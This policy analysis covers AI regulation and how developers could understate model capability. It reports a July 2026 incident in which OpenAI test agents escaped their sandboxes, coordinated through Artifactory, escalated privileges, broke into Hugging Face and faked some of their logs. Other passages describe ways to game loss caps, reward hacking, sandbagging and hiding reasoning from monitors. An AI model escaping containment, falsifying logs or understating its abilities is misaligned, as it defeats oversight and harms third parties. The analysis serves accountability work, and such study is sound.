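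Duties under the EU AI Act apply mainly once a model is "placed on the market", which means first made available on the EU market. Free access counts if it is part of a commercial activity, so a free preview for European businesses would probably qualify. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after its main pretraining run starts as part of the same model's life cycle. A provider therefore can't end its duties by calling the next version an update.

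| What the developer does | California transparency report | EU duties for systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a new model | Due at release | Apply |
| Gives customers a preview to use | Probably due | Probably apply |
| Gives outside testers access before release | Not due | Mostly not yet |
| Releases an update | Due if the developer considers the change substantial | Continue from the earlier version |
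| Uses the model only in-house | Not due, but large developers send the state confidential risk summaries | Disputed |

The California column assumes that the model has passed 10^26 operations.

### Small updates that add up

Suppose the threshold is a score of 50 and a model scored 40 in its last full test. The developer repeats the full test only if an update adds at least 5 points on a quick check. It then releases four updates that each add 3 points.

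| Version | Score | Gain over the previous version | Gain since the full test at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully tested version | 40 | | |
| First update | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| Second update | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| Third update | 49 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth update | 52 | 3 | 12 |

If the developer compares each update with the previous version, the full test is never repeated, and the fourth update crosses the threshold unnoticed. If the developer instead compares each update with the last fully tested version, the second update triggers a new test. Its score of 46 then becomes the baseline, and the fourth update, which is 6 points higher, triggers another test that can detect the crossing.

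Comparing with the last full test also makes the gain easier to detect. If each quick check varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two checks has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so a gain of 3 points could easily be chance, while a gain of 12 is almost three standard deviations.

A fixed 5-point rule can still fail close to the threshold. After the full test at 46, an update that added 4.5 points would bring the model to 50.5, past the threshold of 50, without triggering another test. The developer could avoid this by retesting whenever the model has closed half the gap that remained at its last full test. It would test again at 45 after a full test at 40, and at 48 after one at 46.

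Anthropic used a version of this remedy in its October 2024 policy. It compared a new model with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment, and required another assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines raw compute with improvements in training methods. Three successive increases of 1.6 times would have triggered an assessment, since 1.6^3 is about 4.1. Six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation would also have triggered one. The time limit was useful because better prompts and tools can make a model more capable without changing its parameters.

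SB 53 does not specify which earlier version a developer should use for comparison. A framework that used the previous release could follow the law's wording and still let a large change go unreported. California could close this gap by requiring developers to compare each new version with the last one covered by a full report.

### Disputes over labels

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that the model was not a frontier model. In May, the company added that GPT-4.1 did not introduce new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3, a more capable model it had released two days after GPT-4.1.

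That is a reasonable argument for publishing a shorter report, since a weaker model is less likely to create a new danger, but a poor one for publishing no report. GPT-4.1 was better at coding than GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, and outsiders had to take the company's word that the improvement did not matter for safety. California's SB 53 was not yet in force. It defines "frontier model" by training compute, not by whether the company sells something better, so OpenAI would now have to show that such a model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

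Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro raised a similar question a few weeks earlier. The company released it in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and said it would publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, when the model became generally available. It published one in April, while the model was still a preview, but the public had been using the model for about three weeks by then. A trial period can help a developer find faults before a full launch, but the risk to the public depends on how many people can use the model and for what, not on whether the developer calls it experimental.

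The first major dispute under SB 53 was about a safety classification. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own framework. The group argued that a High rating required special safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them.

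OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this reading in the system card, and its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. But the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

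The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an ambiguous rule before the release. The second criticism is hard to answer because a clarification published with the product looks convenient even when sincere. According to Nolan, the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute does not establish that OpenAI understated the model's autonomy or broke the law.

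### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of the models' hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced or disabled their usual safeguards to measure what they could do. Good elicitation often requires weakening safeguards, but doing so also makes secure containment more important.

Many copies of the models worked as agents, using software tools to complete tasks on their own. They ran in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct route to the internet. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told California legislators that agents in separate sandboxes had improvised a way to pass information to one another through Artifactory, a piece of software in the test environment. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) contains a transcript of the hearing.

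The agents got out through an internal service that fetched software packages from public collections. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they found a previously unknown flaw in the service, gained greater privileges and moved between machines in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

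The agents carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico report quoted by the California Assembly. METR and Redwood Research later investigated the incident. According to the news site Mission Local's summary of their findings, about 1,200 agents discovered the improvised message board and 700 joined the attack. Some agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

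Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion several days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI published its account on 21 July. Lindsay said OpenAI had stopped the tests, deactivated the prototype, and found no evidence that the models had reached OpenAI's customer data or gained broad access to Hugging Face's.

Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the same hearing that an outside testing partner had mistakenly left the models' environment connected to the internet, and that the models had not broken out of a sandbox. Meta also disclosed unauthorised access by its models.

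### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told the hearing that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" but did not say which threshold he meant. Commentators and officials have since offered three explanations.

One argument, which Anthropic's Sam McCandlish made in December, is that the models had used too little training compute. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was no secret that no company met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. But CalMatters' transcript shows that she raised the law's definition of harm as a separate problem, so she probably meant the compute thresholds.

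The compute explanation is possible but unproven. The official documents from the hearing do not give the training compute of the models involved, and outside analysts already thought in 2025 that some OpenAI models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. The explanation is a little stronger for Anthropic, since Guru said one model in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model.

Another explanation is that the law excludes models under test. KQED reported that it "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute's wording is narrower. A critical safety incident can take any of four forms:

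- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

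Only the fourth form has an exception for evaluations, and it covers only those designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so the exception would not clearly apply if agents faked their logs to hide from OpenAI.

Other parts of the law also cover internal models. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing, storing and using a model, as well as deploying it. An incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use. A large developer's framework must cover internal use, and the developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of the resulting catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. However, the statute defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so an unfinished model that has not reached that total may not qualify, even though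 its developer is already a frontier developer.

The official documents best support the third explanation, that the incident did not meet the reporting trigger. There were no known deaths or injuries, and nobody has reported damage close to the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk. The California Assembly similarly summarised the duty as covering incidents that result in death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Cal OES told Mission Local that lawmakers did not intend the duty to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

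There is still some doubt about whether the deception category applies. OpenAI could argue that stealing the answers to a test was nowhere near a catastrophe. A critic could reply that agents able to evade monitoring and enter a company's servers might do far more damage at a hospital or power company. Snow did not discuss this category at the hearing, so it is unclear how Cal OES assessed it.

A finished model trained with more than 10^26 operations and used only in-house could therefore have caused the same incident without triggering a report. A lower compute threshold would not have changed that. California would also need to require reports of serious intrusions that cause neither death nor enormous damage. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed the earlier bill would have covered the attack.

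No evidence so far shows that OpenAI arranged to fall outside the law. It had a technical reason to reduce the safeguards, and it disclosed the incident voluntarily, although only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. California's attorney general has announced an investigation. The review by METR and Redwood Research covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed its failures.

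### OpenAI's request for a broader law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. In *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Constantin (2026) described OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had warned the state about burdensome rules, asking it to imagine the Space Race if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry.

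The proposal would make it less useful to delay a release or call a model an internal tool, because some duties would begin before either decision. But OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is narrow, covering conduct that could both get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would count, and so might an attempt that failed, since the definition requires only that the conduct could have these effects.

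In July, OpenAI disclosed a separate case in which an unreleased model got out of its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The definition would not cover this incident if the model did not get past GitHub's security or expose anyone's secrets. It also would not clearly cover a model that deceived its own developer, or one that took over another company's computers but could not read confidential data. These incidents can be useful warnings because they reveal a failure before it harms anyone else.

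OpenAI had little to lose from a rule covering an incident it had already disclosed, and its competitors would have to follow the same rule. The change would still burden OpenAI, which trains and tests many models that it may never release. California's November recommendations also favour testing throughout development and wider incident reporting, and Ziosi argues that the state must ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents.

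### Models kept in-house under EU law

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that EU law may already apply to some models that a company never releases. This is relevant to the July attack because, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

The AI Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, partly support this argument. Recital 97 exempts a provider's own model when it serves purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products might not qualify. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

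The argument against coverage is that recitals help interpret the law but do not create duties on their own. The binding text applies to providers that place models on the EU market, and it excludes research, testing and development before that point. OpenAI could probably rely on this exclusion for a model in an internal test. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but this exception seems meant for deliberate trials and probably does not cover a model that escapes by accident.

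A company that plans to sell a model in Europe may have to notify the Commission before releasing it. The harder case is a company that never intends to sell its most capable model but uses it to build the products it does sell. The Commission or a court would have to decide whether selling those products in Europe brings the model under the Act.

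## Limits based on pretraining loss

Some proposed limits would apply before a company decides whether to release a model, delay it or keep it in-house. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared safety standards that would use pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training stages. Developers would adopt common limits and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone.

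A limit based on pretraining loss would cap capability by requiring developers to keep a model's loss above a set figure. Lower loss means better prediction, so a developer that wanted to understate its model's capability would report a loss higher than the actual one.

### Loss, perplexity and the choice of tokens

A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) explains how to calculate the loss. For each token, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then average −log p over all N tokens:

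loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a 90 per cent chance adds about 0.11 nats to the sum, and one that it gave a 1 per cent chance adds about 4.6 nats. A perplexity of 11 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens.

Suppose a model's total loss on a 1,000-byte text is 600 nats. Its loss per token then depends on how many tokens the text contains.

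| Tokens in the text | Loss per token | Perplexity | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.4 | 11 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 20 | 0.6 |

The model predicts the text equally well in both cases. But if a rule prohibited any perplexity below 15, the model would be prohibited when the text is split into 250 tokens and allowed when it is split into 200. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes removes the difference, because the text has 1,000 bytes however the developer tokenizes it.

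Developers split text into tokens differently. GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A larger vocabulary usually contains longer tokens, so the same text needs fewer of them and the loss per token rises.

### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's models, although he acknowledged that this would tell competitors more about the company's position. OpenAI had measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports. By November 2026 it had fallen to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model,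 according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Cotra and colleagues found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. At the earlier rate, reaching 0.70 would have taken almost a year and a half. This is a rough extrapolation from a few models, but it suggests that a cap in this range could soon affect training runs.

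Loss has some advantages as a basis for a cap. It summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, and it keeps falling after models reach top scores on ordinary benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so a warning would come before some of the riskiest training.

OpenAI's choice of test text makes the figures hard to check. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them calling the company's internal codebase "a very good held out", meaning a text the model has not seen in training. Because the code is private, the model can't have memorised it from the internet, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Loss on code is also a poor measure of how well a model knows, for example, virology.

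Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected its curve for a change of vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new vocabulary divided the code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's published loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.859 on the old scale. The curve would then hide a real improvement over GPT-4, even if OpenAI had changed the vocabulary for ordinary technical reasons. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI used little test data, but he doubts that such problems explain the curve's overall shape.

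### Similar losses, different capabilities

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December 2026 and published the company's curve. He called loss an excellent research tool and welcomed work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most basic is that pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning.

Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 reports. Each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so OpenAI's losses can't be compared with Anthropic's.

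| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit set at a pretraining loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually indicates a model's minimum capabilities but not its maximum. A very low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is capable, but a high loss doesn't establish that it is weak.

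Earlier research from outside the two companies supports this point. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that new reasoning techniques could cut the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of roughly ten. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. The exact saving is uncertain and varies by benchmark, but a developer under a loss cap could still use these techniques to improve its models.

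The recent figures also suggest that the same drop in loss does not always bring the same gain in capability. OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026, but the same METR analysis found no comparable acceleration in the capability index, 机器之心 reports. A regulator that chose a loss limit to stop a particular capability could therefore set it much too high or too low.

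### How a developer could raise its loss

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make its loss look worse at almost no cost. Customers don't buy pretraining loss, and a company's own staff mostly use the model after reinforcement learning. 机器之心 lists several changes that could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model:

- Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers its loss. They could change that schedule and leave some of the improvement for later training.
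- They could add other training goals alongside next-token prediction, or use a method such as text diffusion, which produces a passage by refining it repeatedly.
- They could format the test text differently from the training text, so that the model predicts it badly for superficial reasons.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), who work at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, give a more extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If it gave every token containing a Z a probability of exactly zero, its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero.

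An auditor would notice that at once, but a smaller distortion could be enough to evade a cap. Suppose a model gives one token in every hundred only a tenth of the probability it otherwise would. The loss on each of those tokens rises by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, so the average loss rises by 0.023. If the cap prohibited losses below 0.70, a model with a true loss of 0.685 would have a measured loss of 0.708 and appear to comply. At OpenAI's 2026 rate of improvement, that 0.023 difference equals nearly eight weeks of progress.

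Larsen and colleagues think competent technical auditors might be able to detect such tricks. They would have to read the training algorithms and inspect the datasets, and might also train the model further to recover abilities the company had hidden. In the example, brief training on ordinary text would probably restore the missing probabilities. If the loss fell quickly from 0.708 to 0.685, the model had almost certainly learned most of what it needed during pretraining.

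Design changes that could have an honest purpose are a harder problem. Predicting several tokens at once, or filling in gaps in a text, may be a better way to train a model, but either could make its ordinary next-token loss a poor measure of what it has learned. An unusual vocabulary might be efficient for one language but raise the loss on another. Larsen and colleagues also mention training data that worsens perplexity in a way that further training can't easily undo. An auditor could confirm that the company had made each of these changes and still not know whether it made them to evade the limit.

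A company's records would help show why it made a change, as they would with a divided training run. The technical explanation would be much less convincing if the change had no measurable effect except a higher loss and came shortly before the model reached the cap.

Neither company had a loss limit to avoid when it published its curve, so the published figures could serve as a baseline. A sudden rise in loss from one model to a more capable one would then need an explanation.

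### A shift to riskier training

Kaplan also objects that a cap on pretraining alone could make AI development more dangerous. Developers would have a reason to take smaller, cheaper pretrained models and put them through much more reinforcement learning. They could even move ordinary text prediction into that later stage, so that after the official measurement the model kept learning what it would otherwise have learned in pretraining.

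Reinforcement learning has its own risks because a model learns whatever earns a high score. If a coding task rewards passing a set of tests, but a flaw lets the model edit those tests, training will reward cheating. Anthropic runs thousands of training tasks, and Kaplan argues that heavy optimisation can magnify the effect of a mistake in one of them. He links some recently reported incidents to faulty tasks.

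As evidence that stronger pretrained models may be safer, Kaplan published results from an automated audit for misaligned behaviour. The audit covered four models that had gone into later training at about the same time, and lower scores were better. Claude Haiku 5.5, with the weakest pretraining, scored 3.19. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, with the strongest pretraining, scored 2.67.

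These results only weakly support the argument. They compare pretrained models of different strengths, but they don't show what would happen if a developer gave a small model much more reinforcement learning to make up for a cap. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising tests, as Kaplan acknowledged, so it may have behaved better partly because it detected that it was being tested.

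There is also evidence that stronger pretraining creates risks. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan replied that developers can also use stronger pretrained models as monitors, and considered unrestricted reinforcement learning more dangerous. That may be right, but nobody has published an experiment directly comparing the two risks.

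His argument supports a broader cap as much as it supports dropping the loss limit. If developers could respond to a pretraining limit by expanding reinforcement learning, regulators could limit both.

### Why the AI Futures Project supports a cap

Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite expecting companies to find ways around it. They analysed a simple version in which developers would not train models with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that this would be good, though not as good as some other ways to slow AI development.

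Larsen and colleagues' main reason is that they want AI development to slow down now. They consider alignment, security and society's preparation for self-improving AI inadequate. Pachocki had acknowledged that loss is not closely tied to evaluations that developers can act on, and that nobody knows how low it can go. They think these uncertainties matter for deciding when to start a slowdown, but see little reason to wait for better answers. Someone who thought a slowdown was premature would find the same uncertainties much more serious.

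They give a similar answer to the problem of reinforcement learning. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build better models despite the cap. A lasting slowdown would therefore need additional limits. But they think an incomplete cap could still be useful, because the benefit of having a real standard to build on is probably greater than the danger that governments and companies would neglect better measures.

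Another problem is that research would continue under the cap. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and companies keep finding better training methods at the 2026 rate for six months, but don't use them in a large run. If the limit then disappeared, the next model could have a loss of about 0.62. Larsen and colleagues call this build-up an overhang. Developers outside the agreement could also get the unused methods through theft or a leak.

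Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang does more harm than good only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained, and that regulators could reduce the burst by lifting the cap gradually. Almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. A cap on pretraining creates a little less than a cap on all capabilities, because developers can keep using improvements in later training. They would support the proposal more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

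They expect others to notice the most obvious manipulation, so the standard could improve over time. They also think a numerical limit is harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case. But their support depends on a reasonable third party judging compliance, and Pachocki did not say who that would be.

### Capability indices and AI's share of research

Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures. These include a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The table compares loss with the index and with AI's share of research work.

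| Measure | Who computes it now | How a developer could understate it | What would make it comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | The developer, on its own data | Raise the measured loss through tokens, formatting or training goals | Loss per byte on the same secret texts, with an outside body running the test |
| Capability index | Epoch AI publishes one, and Anthropic runs its own version | Under-elicit the model or leave out benchmarks on which it does well | The same benchmarks and elicitation rules for every model |
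| AI's share of AI research | The developer, from internal records | Count work as human-led when a person only approves it | One definition, with outside reviewers applying it to a random sample of tasks |

Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for measuring loss. The third party would need to keep the texts secret and replace them regularly. Under a cap, a developer would not want to train on the test texts, since that would lower its loss, but it might deliberately leave similar material out of its training data.

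One advantage of the *Epoch Capabilities Index* is that an outside organisation, Epoch AI, computes it. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of public notes on the method, explains that the index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, and can produce a score from any subset of the benchmarks. This helps when some results are missing, but it also lets a developer leave out tests on which its model is strong.

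The effect could easily decide whether a model exceeds a cap. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, with 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. With a cap of 165, Astra would be over the limit on its overall score but under it on software engineering alone. Claude Fable 5.1, which scores 164 overall and 167 on software engineering, would have the opposite result.

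Scores from different versions of the index are not interchangeable either. Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 on Anthropic's version, more than 10 points above its public score. According to the companion page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and overlaps little with the public data. Anthropic also tested Claude models with its best internal set-up but OpenAI's models with the publicly available one, which may have understated the performance of OpenAI's models.

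Even the public scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, a score of about 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A cap within that range would need a rule for results that don't show clearly whether the model exceeds it.

Kaplan argues that a company can lower its index score only by making its product worse or by lying, and that either would harm the company more than a high loss would. This is mostly true for a released model, because outsiders can repeat the tests. The argument is less convincing for an internal model, whose developer could get a low score by under-eliciting its capabilities.

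AI's share of research comes closest to measuring the danger that Pachocki and Kaplan both worry about, AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that this share and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance. Anthropic published its own measurement of the share in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor it.

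The result depends heavily on what counts as AI-led work. If an AI system designs an experiment, writes the code and analyses the data, and an engineer approves each step, a company could describe the project as almost entirely AI-led or as human-led. The share of work led by AI also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.33 times as fast (1 / 0.75). The real effect could be larger because AI also helps with work that people lead.

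A rule could avoid some of these measurement problems by applying to every new frontier model, regardless of score. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that developers wait a set number of days after training such a model before using it for AI research. In late November, Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. A fixed delay gives developers less reason to lower a test result, but Amodei's rule would cover only models that advance the frontier, so someone would still have to decide which models do.

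If crossing any one of several limits stopped development, a developer would have to understate every measure to avoid a pause. Suppose loss, the index and AI's research share each had a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous advance. If their errors were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time. Some of the errors probably are independent, since a poor prompt can lower an index score without affecting pretraining loss. But a developer that computes all three measures and wants to avoid a pause has a reason to understate each of them, and the chance that all three miss the advance could then be much closer to 30 per cent.

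## The access independent testers need

When a developer computes every measure of its own model, outsiders can check the results only if they see things the developer normally keeps private. What they need to see depends on why the score was too low. If the model in the opening example scored 48 because the company allowed one attempt per task, a tester could discover that by allowing ten. If the company ran the test five times and published the lowest score, the tester would learn more from the log of those five runs than from running the test again.

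| Source of the understatement | Access most likely to reveal it | What could still hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | A helpful-only version, permission to fine-tune, and enough time and computing to try other methods | Better methods that nobody has found yet |
| Selective reporting | Logs of every test run, including discarded ones, and interviews with the staff who ran them | Runs that never entered the log |
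| Divided training runs | Compute records, training plans and saved copies of the model | Computing rented from another company |
| Relabelled releases | Earlier versions, internal models and the dates when staff began to use them | New tools or prompts that improve a model without changing its version number |
| A manipulated metric | The test data, the training code and permission to train the model further | A design change that also has a plausible technical purpose |

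### What each kind of access can show

Anyone who can send questions to a released model may be able to prove that its published score was too low. Suppose the threshold is 50, the developer reported 48, and an outsider runs the same test nine times and averages 53. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95 per cent margin of error on that average is about 2 points, so the model is clearly above the threshold. If the outsider also averages 48, that is much weaker evidence that the model is below it, because the public version refuses some requests and better prompts might have raised the score. Testers therefore need deeper access mainly to check whether a low score is accurate.

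A helpful-only version removes most of the refusals. But a developer could, by mistake or on purpose, supply one that is less capable than the public version. Testers can check for this by giving both versions the same harmless tasks. If the public version solves 70 per cent of a set of coding problems and the helpful-only version solves 55 per cent, the testers should find out why before relying on its hacking scores.

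The model's written reasoning helps testers explain a failure, because the score would be the same whether the model lacked the knowledge, misread the required format, or recognised the test and answered vaguely. A summary of the reasoning is less useful because it may omit the sentence that reveals the cause. Even the full text is incomplete, since newer models can solve more problems without writing out the steps.

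Testers who are allowed to fine-tune a model can look for abilities that prompting doesn't bring out. They can also check whether brief training on ordinary text lowers a suspiciously high pretraining loss. The developer can run this training on its own servers so that the testers never hold the weights. But the developer then controls the training settings, and a limit of, say, 100 training examples might be too low to recover a hidden ability.

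Access to earlier versions of a model lets testers measure how much a series of small updates has added. Testers also need access to internal models, because a company's best model is often not available to the public. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton calculated from METR's data that Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on the company's own capability index between late February and late September 2026. For comparison, Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored only about 3 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that index.

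Testers cannot tell from a finished model whether its developer trained it in one run or two. To find out, they need hardware logs, training plans and saved copies of the model, although these reveal little about what the model can do.

Complete evaluation logs would show whether a developer published only its lowest score. Testers can check for missing runs by comparing the logs with compute records. If the log lists three runs of 5 billion tokens each, but the evaluation team used 25 billion tokens that week, two runs may be missing. Testers can then ask staff what the extra tokens were for, or why they discarded a run. Interviews work best alongside records, because people forget details and may not want to embarrass their colleagues.

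Reviewers can find weak reasoning with even modest access to internal documents. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covered automated research. According to METR, the non-public material included the questions from a staff survey, details of the follow-up with participants and an internal review of the report. METR found that the survey was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

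METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. If it had relied only on Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed, because the report supported that conclusion poorly. METR expected Anthropic to amend the public version.

### Time, computing and the right to publish

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had 10 business days to test it and could see the model's reasoning. That is half the time the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. METR ran a few tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. This gave it a broad picture quickly. But if Anthropic had under-elicited the model on those benchmarks, METR could have underestimated its capability too.

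Testers also need a large computing budget. A test with 100 tasks, ten attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt could use 50 billion tokens. A tester with 5 billion would have to allow only one attempt per task or cap each attempt at 5 million tokens, and either change could lower the score.

Access is of little use to the public if the developer can stop the tester from publishing. METR has worked under several arrangements in 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and the full text of the models' reasoning. The table compares the pilot with the test of Mythos 5.1 and with METR's longer assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026.

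| METR's work | Access | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February to March | Internal models with full reasoning, and private information about their use and monitoring | Could withdraw silently or redact private information, but could not veto the final report |
| Mythos 5.1 before release | 10 business days with the model, benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
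| Assessment of Anthropic, August to October | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact private information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

Companies could withdraw silently from the pilot, which created the same problem of selective reporting as publishing the lowest of five scores. If a company could leave after seeing an unfavourable draft, the published report would cover only the companies content to stay. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the pilot's design. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stood by its conclusions but said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

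### METR's assessment of Anthropic

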